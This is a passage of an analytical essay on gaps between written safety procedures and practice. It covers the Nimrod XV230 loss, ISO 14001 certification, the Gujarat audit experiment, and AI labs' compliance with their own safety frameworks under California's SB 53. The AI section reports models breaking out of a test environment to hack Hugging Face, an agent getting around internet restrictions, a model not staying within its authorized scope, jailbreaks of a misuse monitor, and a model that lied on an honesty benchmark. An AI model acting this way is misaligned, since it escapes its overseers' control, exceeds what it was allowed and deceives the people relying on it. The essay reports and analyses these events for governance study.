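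The cost pressure Rasmussen described is easy to recognize here. After a defence review in 1998, the organization that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A Nimrod report from the same year had already warned about shrinking resources and rising demands. According to the Review's thirteenth chapter (hosted in part by the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA), the old fleet needed more care and vigilance, but safety "slipped off the top of the agenda".

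#### The verdict on paper exercises

The Review concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk, and that the RAF would not have lost XV230. It called the actual safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". This judgment was made in hindsight, but it is strong because the team had already listed the hazard, H73, and needed only to investigate it.

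Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Outside consultants wrote long documents about equipment they might never have seen, set out to argue that it was safe instead of asking why it might not be, and left the result on a shelf. The complete Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Auditors didn't help much, because they tended to examine process rather than substance. A witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly complained that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was actually happening.

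He still considered safety cases invaluable if people used them properly, and recommended that the services write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name.

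In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own internal procedures, and apologized. The procedures may well have been adequate as written.

### Drift compared with symbolic adoption

| | Practical drift | Symbolic adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | People mean to follow the procedure, or have forgotten it | Managers want the appearance and never plan to change the work |
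| Speed | Months or years | Present from the first day |
| Who knows | Each group knows its own shortcuts, and managers may know of none | The managers who decided it, and usually the staff |
| What an audit sees | Old procedures and records that may be honest, copied or missing | Complete documents that people prepared for the audit |
| What remedies it | Telling managers, then restoring the practice or rewriting the rule | Giving managers a reason to want the result |

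The Nimrod case has features of both drift and symbolic adoption. The growing tolerance of fuel leaks was drift. Most of those involved were probably not trying to fool anyone, since their belief that the aircraft was safe anyway seems to have been sincere, but they treated the safety case as a formality from the start, much as symbolic adopters do. BAE's silence about the open hazards was deliberate. There were also two kinds of gap. The project team and QinetiQ broke written rules, which is policy-practice decoupling. The ministry as a whole obtained a safety case, as the regulations required, but the document failed to make the aircraft safer, which is means-ends decoupling.

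Drift can also become more deliberate even when the work stays the same. A supervisor at the chemical plant who learns in June that nobody runs the pump may decide to say nothing, because the audit is in July and the forms are complete. Until then, she was relying on the good faith that Meyer and Rowan described. Now she knows the forms are false when she countersigns them, so telling her about the pump will no longer solve the problem.

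## Conditions that widen or narrow the gap

A supervisor who knows that nobody runs the emergency pump can restore the weekly test or keep countersigning the forms. The chemical plant's managers face a larger version of this choice when a customer first asks for an ISO 14001 certificate. They can build a system that people will use, or one that mainly produces documents. Several conditions affect their choice, and simple arithmetic shows how these conditions combine.

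### The plant's decision

A real system costs C per year, including the hours people spend on tests, training and repairs. A ceremonial system costs k, because the plant still needs a manual, forms and an auditor. Both systems earn the certificate, which brings in extra sales worth R. The real system also has internal benefits worth B, such as less wasted material and fewer breakdowns. Someone exposes a ceremonial system with probability p each year, and exposure costs the plant L in fines, lost contracts and repairs.

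Value of a real system = R + B − C

Value of a ceremonial system = R − k − pL

The plant does better with the real system when the first value is larger, which is when

B + pL > C − k

Suppose a real safety system costs $500,000 (C) and returns $150,000 in benefits (B), while a ceremonial one costs $80,000 (k) and loses the organization $1 million if it is exposed (L). After its benefits, the real system costs $270,000 more, so it is the cheaper choice only if the probability of exposure (p) is above 0.27. An auditor who only compares documents with each other probably exposes ceremonial systems far less often than that.

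R drops out of the condition because the plant gets the same reward whether its system is real or ceremonial. The reward does affect whether a plant wants a certificate. Imagine 100 plants with these costs, a 10% chance of exposure, and internal benefits spread evenly from 0 to 500. If the certificate is worth 150, a ceremonial system loses money, and only the 30 plants with the largest internal benefits get certified, all with real systems. If the certificate is worth 250, all 100 plants get certified, but only 36 have real systems. Raising the reward to 1,000 doesn't change either number.

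The result is different if a plant that is exposed also loses the reward. The ceremonial system is then worth (1 − p)R − k − pL, and the condition becomes

B + p(L + R) > C − k

| Reward for the certificate (R) | Certified plants | Real systems if an exposed plant keeps R | Real systems if it loses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 250 | 100 | 36 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 36 | 56 |

A customer who insists on safety certificates but never drops a supplier for faking one can get many more certificates by paying more for them, but hardly any more safety.

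In the model, managers know these figures and choose between two options, so practical drift doesn't fit it. But the model still shows what to look for in the research. A firm's motives affect B, its circumstances affect C, and the people watching it affect p and L.

### Why the firm wanted the certificate

Firms that expect a large internal benefit have a reason to use their system even when nobody is checking. Boiral and Roy's *ISO 9000* (2007) tested how much motives matter in 872 certified Canadian firms, a far larger sample than in any of the interview studies. Both the kind of motive and its strength played a key role in how well firms implemented the standard and what problems certification caused them. However, the firms were already certified, so managers whose systems turned out well may remember having had better reasons than they did.

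In Greece after the 2008 financial crisis, certificates became more popular while outside pressure weakened. *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* (Iatridis and Kesidou, 2018) reports that the number of ISO 14001 certificates there rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013. (The paper gives the increase as 225%, but it is 125%.) Iatridis and Kesidou interviewed people at 45 certified firms to find out what the firms did with the standard.

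Some Greek firms implemented the standard only symbolically, because they could defend their legitimacy at home without the expense of substantive implementation. Others implemented it substantively even though pressure in Greece was weak. Some of these firms wanted to stand out from competitors abroad and restore their reputation with foreign customers, while others wanted to become more efficient and strengthen their position in the Greek market. Iatridis and Kesidou conclude that internal motives matter even in a crisis, and that the relationship between outside pressure and substantive implementation may not be linear.

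The exporters' motive is only partly internal, because a firm that implements ISO 14001 properly to impress German buyers is responding to outside pressure. In the model, these firms may have had the same B as their neighbours but a higher p and L, because their customers were more demanding. The firms that wanted efficiency are better evidence for internal motives. The study can show that some firms take each of these routes but not how many, because it relies on 45 interviews and did not measure the work itself.

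*Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, a study of eight small Spanish firms, makes the stronger claim that internal causes matter more than outside pressure. Its 65 interviews included general managers, middle managers and employees, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on the people who chose to seek certification. The study also describes the standard as elastic, meaning firms can fit it to their daily work in very different ways.

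This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that outside pressure leads to symbolic adoption, because the study describes the pressures on its eight certified firms as similar. If they are, differences in how the firms use their systems will have internal causes, but pressure could still be the reason all eight have a certificate. To find out whether pressure matters, researchers would need to compare firms under different amounts of it.

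Motives are also hard to classify as simply symbolic or substantive. A survey by Bansal and Roth in 2000 found that companies had environmental programs partly to compete better, partly to satisfy norms and regulations, and partly because they thought it was right. Misangyi (2016), in *Institutional complexity and the meaning of loose coupling*, compared 28 business facilities that had adopted an environmental management system. He recorded which of the expected practices each facility had, which it lacked, and the reasons it gave for adopting the system, rather than classifying it as symbolic or substantive.

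He used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that regularly occur together and suits studies with too few cases for ordinary statistics. The practices that facilities carried out or skipped were systematically connected to their stated reasons. These connections differed considerably between reasons, and the skipped practices were especially informative.

A plant that wants to save money might measure its solvent use every day but never train staff in environmental policy. Its work departs from its procedures when judged by the standard, but not when judged by the plant's own goal. Misangyi cites the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who warned that a researcher with only one goal in mind may find a mismatch where the action fits another goal well.

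This is a useful correction to studies that infer from missing practices that managers are insincere. But people downstream of the plant rely on the whole system, and it doesn't help them that the owner had no use for the missing parts.

### Who is watching and what they can do

In the model, the expected loss from faking a system is the chance of exposure, p, multiplied by the loss from exposure, L. It is zero if customers often find faked systems but do nothing about them (L = 0), or if they would cancel every contract but never check (p = 0).

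Certified firms in China seem to behave much as the model predicts. *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) found that they choose their level of compliance strategically, depending on their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitor them and what sanctions they expect. All of them held the same certificate, so a buyer couldn't tell from it which suppliers were following the standard because of another customer's monitoring.

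Christmann and Taylor's study is the most direct evidence that customers' attention narrows the gap. But it covers a single country and has a selection problem, because strict buyers may pick suppliers that already work carefully. The Greek exporters also took the standard more seriously when they were selling to demanding markets, which supports the study's result.

Close attention from regulators can narrow the gap. In a 2010 study of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. But facilities that made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to keep it than those that made it without such a threat.

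The two results are consistent if the threat affects who joins. Under a threat, making the promise may get the regulator to back off, which attracts facilities that want only that, just as a higher R attracts plants with ceremonial systems. Close surveillance continues after a facility joins, so it makes breaking the promise riskier. Short and Toffel give a somewhat different explanation, that threats undermine an organization's own sense that it ought to comply. The results are compatible with both explanations.

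Studies disagree about whether government pressure helps. In their review of earlier research, Iatridis and Kesidou describe one study in which it led firms to take more environmental initiative, and others suggesting that it persuades firms to adopt ISO 14001 but isn't enough to make them use it. The findings may differ partly because studies treat all pressure as the same. A rule that suppliers must be certified increases the reward for having a certificate, while an unannounced inspection of equipment increases the chance that a plant will be caught ignoring its procedures. Both count as "external pressure" in a questionnaire, but only the inspection gives a plant whose system exists just on paper much reason to change.

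### When results are hard to see

Watching a firm closely does less to narrow the gap when the observer can't tell whether the work succeeded, as is often the case with safety. Even a plant's own managers may not know whether its environmental training has made a spill less likely.

Misangyi cites earlier studies in which businesses separated their environmental programs from their daily work because the technology was uncertain and nobody was sure which measures would protect the environment. Managers may sincerely adopt a program and then not know how to carry it out. In the model, they can't estimate the benefit, B, so it is easy to leave out of a budget.

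Closer checking could even draw firms further from the goal a standard is meant to serve. Frank Wijen argued in 2014 that when practices, causes and results are hard to observe, the people who write standards turn to uniform rules and strong incentives, because they can at least verify that firms follow the rules. Firms then work through a checklist and lose sight of the goal. They are more likely to be caught if they break a rule, but not if they follow the rules and still miss the goal.

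Wijen's argument is theoretical, and it probably doesn't apply to every rule. When following a rule usually helps, as with locking out a machine before repairing it, stricter checking will prevent injuries even if some workers think only of the checklist. The argument is strongest for goals such as a healthy ecosystem or a good safety culture, where there is no reliable list of actions that produce the result. Measuring results would avoid the problem, but results can't be measured well in these fields.

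### Whether the firm is able to comply

The model assumes the plant could have a real system if it paid C. A small firm may not have the money, or anyone who understands the pump. Its C is then so high that no realistic chance of exposure will make a real system worthwhile, and more pressure will lead it to give up the certificate or hide the gap better.

Little evidence separates organizations' ability to follow their procedures from their willingness to do so. Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises to self-regulate. These facilities may have lacked competent staff, but they may just as easily have cared less. The internal conditions in the Spanish study could include a lack of resources, which one would expect in small firms. But the study covered only eight firms, all of them small, so it can't show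 whether larger ones do better.

In the Greek interviews, some firms implemented the standard substantively despite the severe crisis because they expected it to save money or win foreign customers. This gives some reason not to overstate the importance of ability. A firm short of cash may find the efficiency gains more attractive than a rich one would.

### Whom the auditor depends on

All of this assumes that auditors will report a faked system when they find one, even though the audited firm pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit for their pay. It provides the best evidence on any of the conditions here because it randomly assigned plants to different audit systems.

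The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential since 1996. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, as firms do for ISO 14001 certification.

To prevent dishonest audits, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required each audit team to be recertified every two years, and allowed the regulator to disqualify an auditor for an inaccurate report. But the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the information was unreliable.

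Audit prices also suggest that auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

#### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that started in 2009. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the audit system changed in four ways.

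- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
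- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of control plants. The auditors of those plants had not been told to expect the re-checks, which did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups.

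#### How the reports changed

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

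Across all pollutants, re-checks at control plants found about 56% of readings within the limits, but auditors reported that about 85% were. This gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about 5 points under the reformed system. Some false reporting remained, with auditors still placing 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Cheating by plants, rather than by auditors, can explain only a little of the difference between audit results and unannounced re-checks. Audits took place on dates arranged in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off before the re-check, much as staff prepare for certification audits. But the reformed audits were also on arranged dates, and their results differed little from the re-checks.

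Some audit firms, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, worked in both groups at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The new system therefore didn't simply attract more honest people, since the same firms could evidently measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to.

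#### How the pollution changed

Reports became more honest, and the plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. Pollution varied so much that this reduction is larger than it may sound. For organic matter in water at plants that discharged it without further treatment, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, re-checks averaged 191 and the standard deviation was 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit.

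Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty control plants also contribute a lot to the average, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

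The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, and many of them evidently stayed above the limit.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant exceeding the limit by less than half, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. The experiment made violations more likely to be exposed at all the plants, but a plant slightly above the limit could still carry on after an honest report with little risk of either penalty.

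#### Which part worked

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. Even with re-checks, they would still want a reputation for leniency unless they were randomly assigned, because the plant would choose whom to hire next year.

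The evidence on each part of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. Auditors whose control plants had recently been re-checked became more accurate at control plants, which suggests that merely knowing about re-checks had an effect.

The package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, by the researchers' tentative estimate. It ran for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges doing the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

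Paying auditors for agreement with a second check would also be harder under management system standards. In Gujarat, a second person can check an auditor's number by measuring the same chimney. An ISO 14001 auditor judges whether a system conforms to the standard, and two honest auditors may disagree. Paying them for agreement might teach them to record only what is easy to agree on, such as whether a form has a signature. Random assignment and central payment don't have this problem, but the experiment doesn't estimate what they would achieve alone.

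### The proxy compliance model

In a theoretical paper, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) reach similar conclusions about companies that sell AI systems. They model a vendor, a customer that builds the vendor's system into its work, and a regulator that can punish harm only when there is evidence of it. The vendor separately chooses how open to make its system to outside checks and how much to spend on preventing harm. Customers can see how open the system is, and will buy only if that openness meets some minimum, such as a required set of documents.

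The vendor meets this minimum exactly. More openness would cost money and give the regulator more evidence against it. How much harm it prevents depends on something else:

prevention = penalty × (chance of evidence + strength of independent audits) ÷ cost of prevention

This omits a term for how the customer's monitoring responds to the vendor's choice. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

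The formula does not include the vendor's earnings from the sale, just as the plant's condition did not include R. A more valuable contract gives the vendor a stronger reason to produce the documents but no stronger reason to prevent harm. But the plant chooses between two systems, while the vendor can choose any amount of prevention. In the vendor's model, unlike the plant's, documents also make evidence easier to find, so a higher minimum leads to somewhat more prevention.

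A high cost of switching to another vendor can also widen the gap. A customer that can't leave gets little from discovering a fault, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of exposure and spends less on prevention. The same could happen to a car maker with only one possible supplier of brake parts.

In the paper's example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, that chance falls only to 37%. Making it much easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The audits could do this alone, because the appendix puts the required audit strength at about 0.42, whatever the switching cost, and the example uses 1.

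These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and a result of zero harm reflects the simple formula more than any real product. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can become ceremonial, in which case they add little to the vendor's risk. For example, the old audits in Gujarat were frequent, mandatory and carried out by an outside firm, but their effective strength was close to zero.

### How strong the evidence is

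The conditions below are in rough order of how good the evidence for them is.

| Condition | Effect on the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The audited firm chooses and pays the auditor | Widens | Strong in one setting: a randomized experiment on 473 Indian plants, which tested several changes together |
| Customers monitor the firm and punish faking | Narrows | Moderate: a study of certified firms in China, with some support from Greek exporters, but no random assignment |
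| Regulators watch the firm closely | Narrows | Moderate: American facilities under the Clean Air Act, again without random assignment |
| The firm wants the certificate mainly for outsiders | Widens | Moderate: 872 Canadian firms and several interview studies, but firms describe their own motives |
| The firm makes its promise under an explicit threat | Widens | Limited: the same American study |
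| The firm lacks the money or skill to comply | Widens | Weak: few studies separate ability from willingness |
| Results are hard to observe | Widens, mainly by making rules less effective | Weak: mostly theory |
| Customers can't easily switch supplier | Widens | Theory only |
| The certificate brings a larger reward | More certificates, but little more real implementation unless exposure forfeits the reward | Theory only |

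## Whether AI labs keep to their published safety rules

The leading AI developers publish their safety frameworks, and they release a system card with most new models, so anyone can check the two for mismatches. Outsiders can rarely compare a chemical plant's manual with the work done there, because the plant can keep the manual private. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have risked fines in California for breaking their own frameworks.

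AI developers have sometimes followed their published safety rules even when doing so seriously hurt their interests. They have also interpreted the rules in ways that suited them, rewritten them, and in at least one case apparently ignored them. One would expect them to keep fairly close to the rules, because among certified firms the gap between procedure and practice seems to narrow when somebody is watching and can impose a penalty.

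### What SB 53 requires

The fines come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it.

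The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it recognizes dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it manages models used inside the company. The law does not set a threshold or prescribe a safeguard for any of these subjects.

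Whenever the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results, which it can do in a system card. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

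A developer may change its framework at any time, even to make it weaker. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Under California's SB 53, AI developers write their own safety rules on subjects the state lists, and they are the first to judge whether they have followed them. A plant certified to ISO 14001 also writes most of its own procedures, but it has to satisfy an outside standard and an outside auditor. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

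SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague, because skipping a particular test violates the law only if the developer promised to run it. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to owe it, although several violations would add up and a public finding of a violation could do more damage.

The policy analyst Dean Ball considers it a strength that the law doesn't prescribe specific standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones. Even if he is right that legislators shouldn't write the standards, his argument doesn't settle who should check whether labs follow them.

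### Where the accusations come from

Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is the group's own account of several cases. A campaign group has reason to look for violations but little reason to record the rules that companies kept, so the number of accusations doesn't measure how often developers comply. But other people can check some of the group's claims because it works largely from published documents.

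### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI is supposed to respond to a High rating in cybersecurity by tightening its security, guarding against misuse by customers and helping defenders prepare. It is also supposed to protect against the model behaving deceptively when employees use it heavily for research inside the company. A model that is good at hacking might otherwise sabotage that research or copy itself to an outside computer.

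OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to be treated this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one of those tests, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

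OpenAI introduced safeguards against customer misuse, such as an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests, but it is less clear how well they work. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its other layers of protection made the remaining risk acceptable.

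The dispute is about the safeguards for using models inside the company. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity required these safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

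*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already achieved the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

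OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on indirect tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgment.

According to the system card, OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks. The accusation therefore depends mainly on whether the framework required more.

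The timing counts against OpenAI because it published its interpretation in the same document that announced the High rating, when the stricter reading would already have applied. If the wording did not match its intention, OpenAI could have corrected the framework before the release, and SB 53 would have required it only to publish a justification for the change.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and about autonomy differently. Because it could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, it applied the safeguards against misuse. It admitted that it could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but took the lack of evidence as a reason to leave out the internal safeguards. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress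 after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage cyber operations. The precaution OpenAI took with cybersecurity would have favoured applying the internal safeguards too.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Whether the July models were "Critical"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable unreleased system.

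Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had said that it needed the internal safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. These models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. His question is harder to answer than the first accusation because it relies on OpenAI's own interpretation of the rule. It does not prove that the safeguards were missing, since outsiders could not see what OpenAI had in place.

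The breach also raised the question of whether the models were Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, a model reaches this level if it can independently find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

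Calvin thought the unreleased model looked very much like a match, and Johnston said a plain reading supported that view. But Johnston conceded that this was open to dispute, because the models might not have exploited the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second way to reach Critical does not depend on how serious the flaws are, and it seems closer to what happened, though people could still disagree about whether the strategy was new or the target well defended.

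OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

OpenAI became more cautious in August. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused for two weeks the stage of training that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release that gave only a small group of testers the full hacking capabilities.

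OpenAI gave its flagship model the worst possible rating and delayed valuable work, which is good evidence that the framework affects what the company does. The framework lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate standards, so it may require only a short pause. But OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced the rating, and it decided for itself when its controls were good enough. The rating also does not establish whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had already met the threshold for it in July.

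OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. The company said it would stop most other work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. These decisions were also costly, but they are weaker evidence that a written rule was binding, because by then OpenAI faced investigations and bad publicity that would have given it reason to stop even without a framework.

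### Risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Under it, the company assesses each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It assigns the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards.

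OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gives a tier for any of the four risks, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations of SB 53. It considered the missing tier for loss of control especially serious, because the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

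OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices meet particular legal requirements. This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had rated Astra under the older framework and published the rating. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the older framework has no rating that could replace the missing tier.

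OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would probably not satisfy SB 53, which requires developers to publish a summary of the assessments made under their frameworks and of the results. Related tests, such as outside researchers' tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to sabotage research, are no substitute for the tiers. Without the tier, a reader cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI has committed to.

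Of all the accusations made since SB 53 took effect, this one looks closest to a plain breach. Checking it only requires looking for a number the company had said it would assign, not judging how dangerous a model is. It is also the easiest to fix. OpenAI could publish the tiers without changing its models, so publishing them would not by itself make anyone safer.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a more precise rule than most. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when pressed to do so. A week later, xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time.

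According to Gallagher, xAI defended the release by saying the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. She replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with coding models, because they act on computers instead of only answering questions. A coding model might, for example, skip a safety test and still report it as done.

xAI broke the rule unless its framework made an exception for coding models, and Gallagher mentions none. The figures come from the accuser, but the rule and the result are both numerical, which leaves little room for interpretation. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI risked only embarrassment.

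xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty.) If the test had 1,000 questions, its margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the company could not be confident that the true rate was below 50%. The limit is also very generous. A model that lies on almost half the questions complies with the rule, which is a good example of how means-ends decoupling can begin with the choice of a threshold.

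### Google's update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

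A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that for seven days Google had pointed to evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro instead.

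The release dates fit that inference but do not prove it. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the jump, because the ordinary model uses less computation on each question. Even so, the score had nearly doubled from the 45.1% Google reported for the previous version of Deep Think, which is hard to call anything but a material increase.

If Google ran additional evaluations before the launch, it may have followed its framework without publishing them. SB 53 would also have required a public summary if the update was a substantially modified model. But the law lets each developer explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so an outsider would have trouble proving a violation even with the benchmark scores.

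### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards or pause.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It activated the protections as a precaution, without having determined that the model could do this. They made the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) harder to steal and added filters against questions about such weapons.

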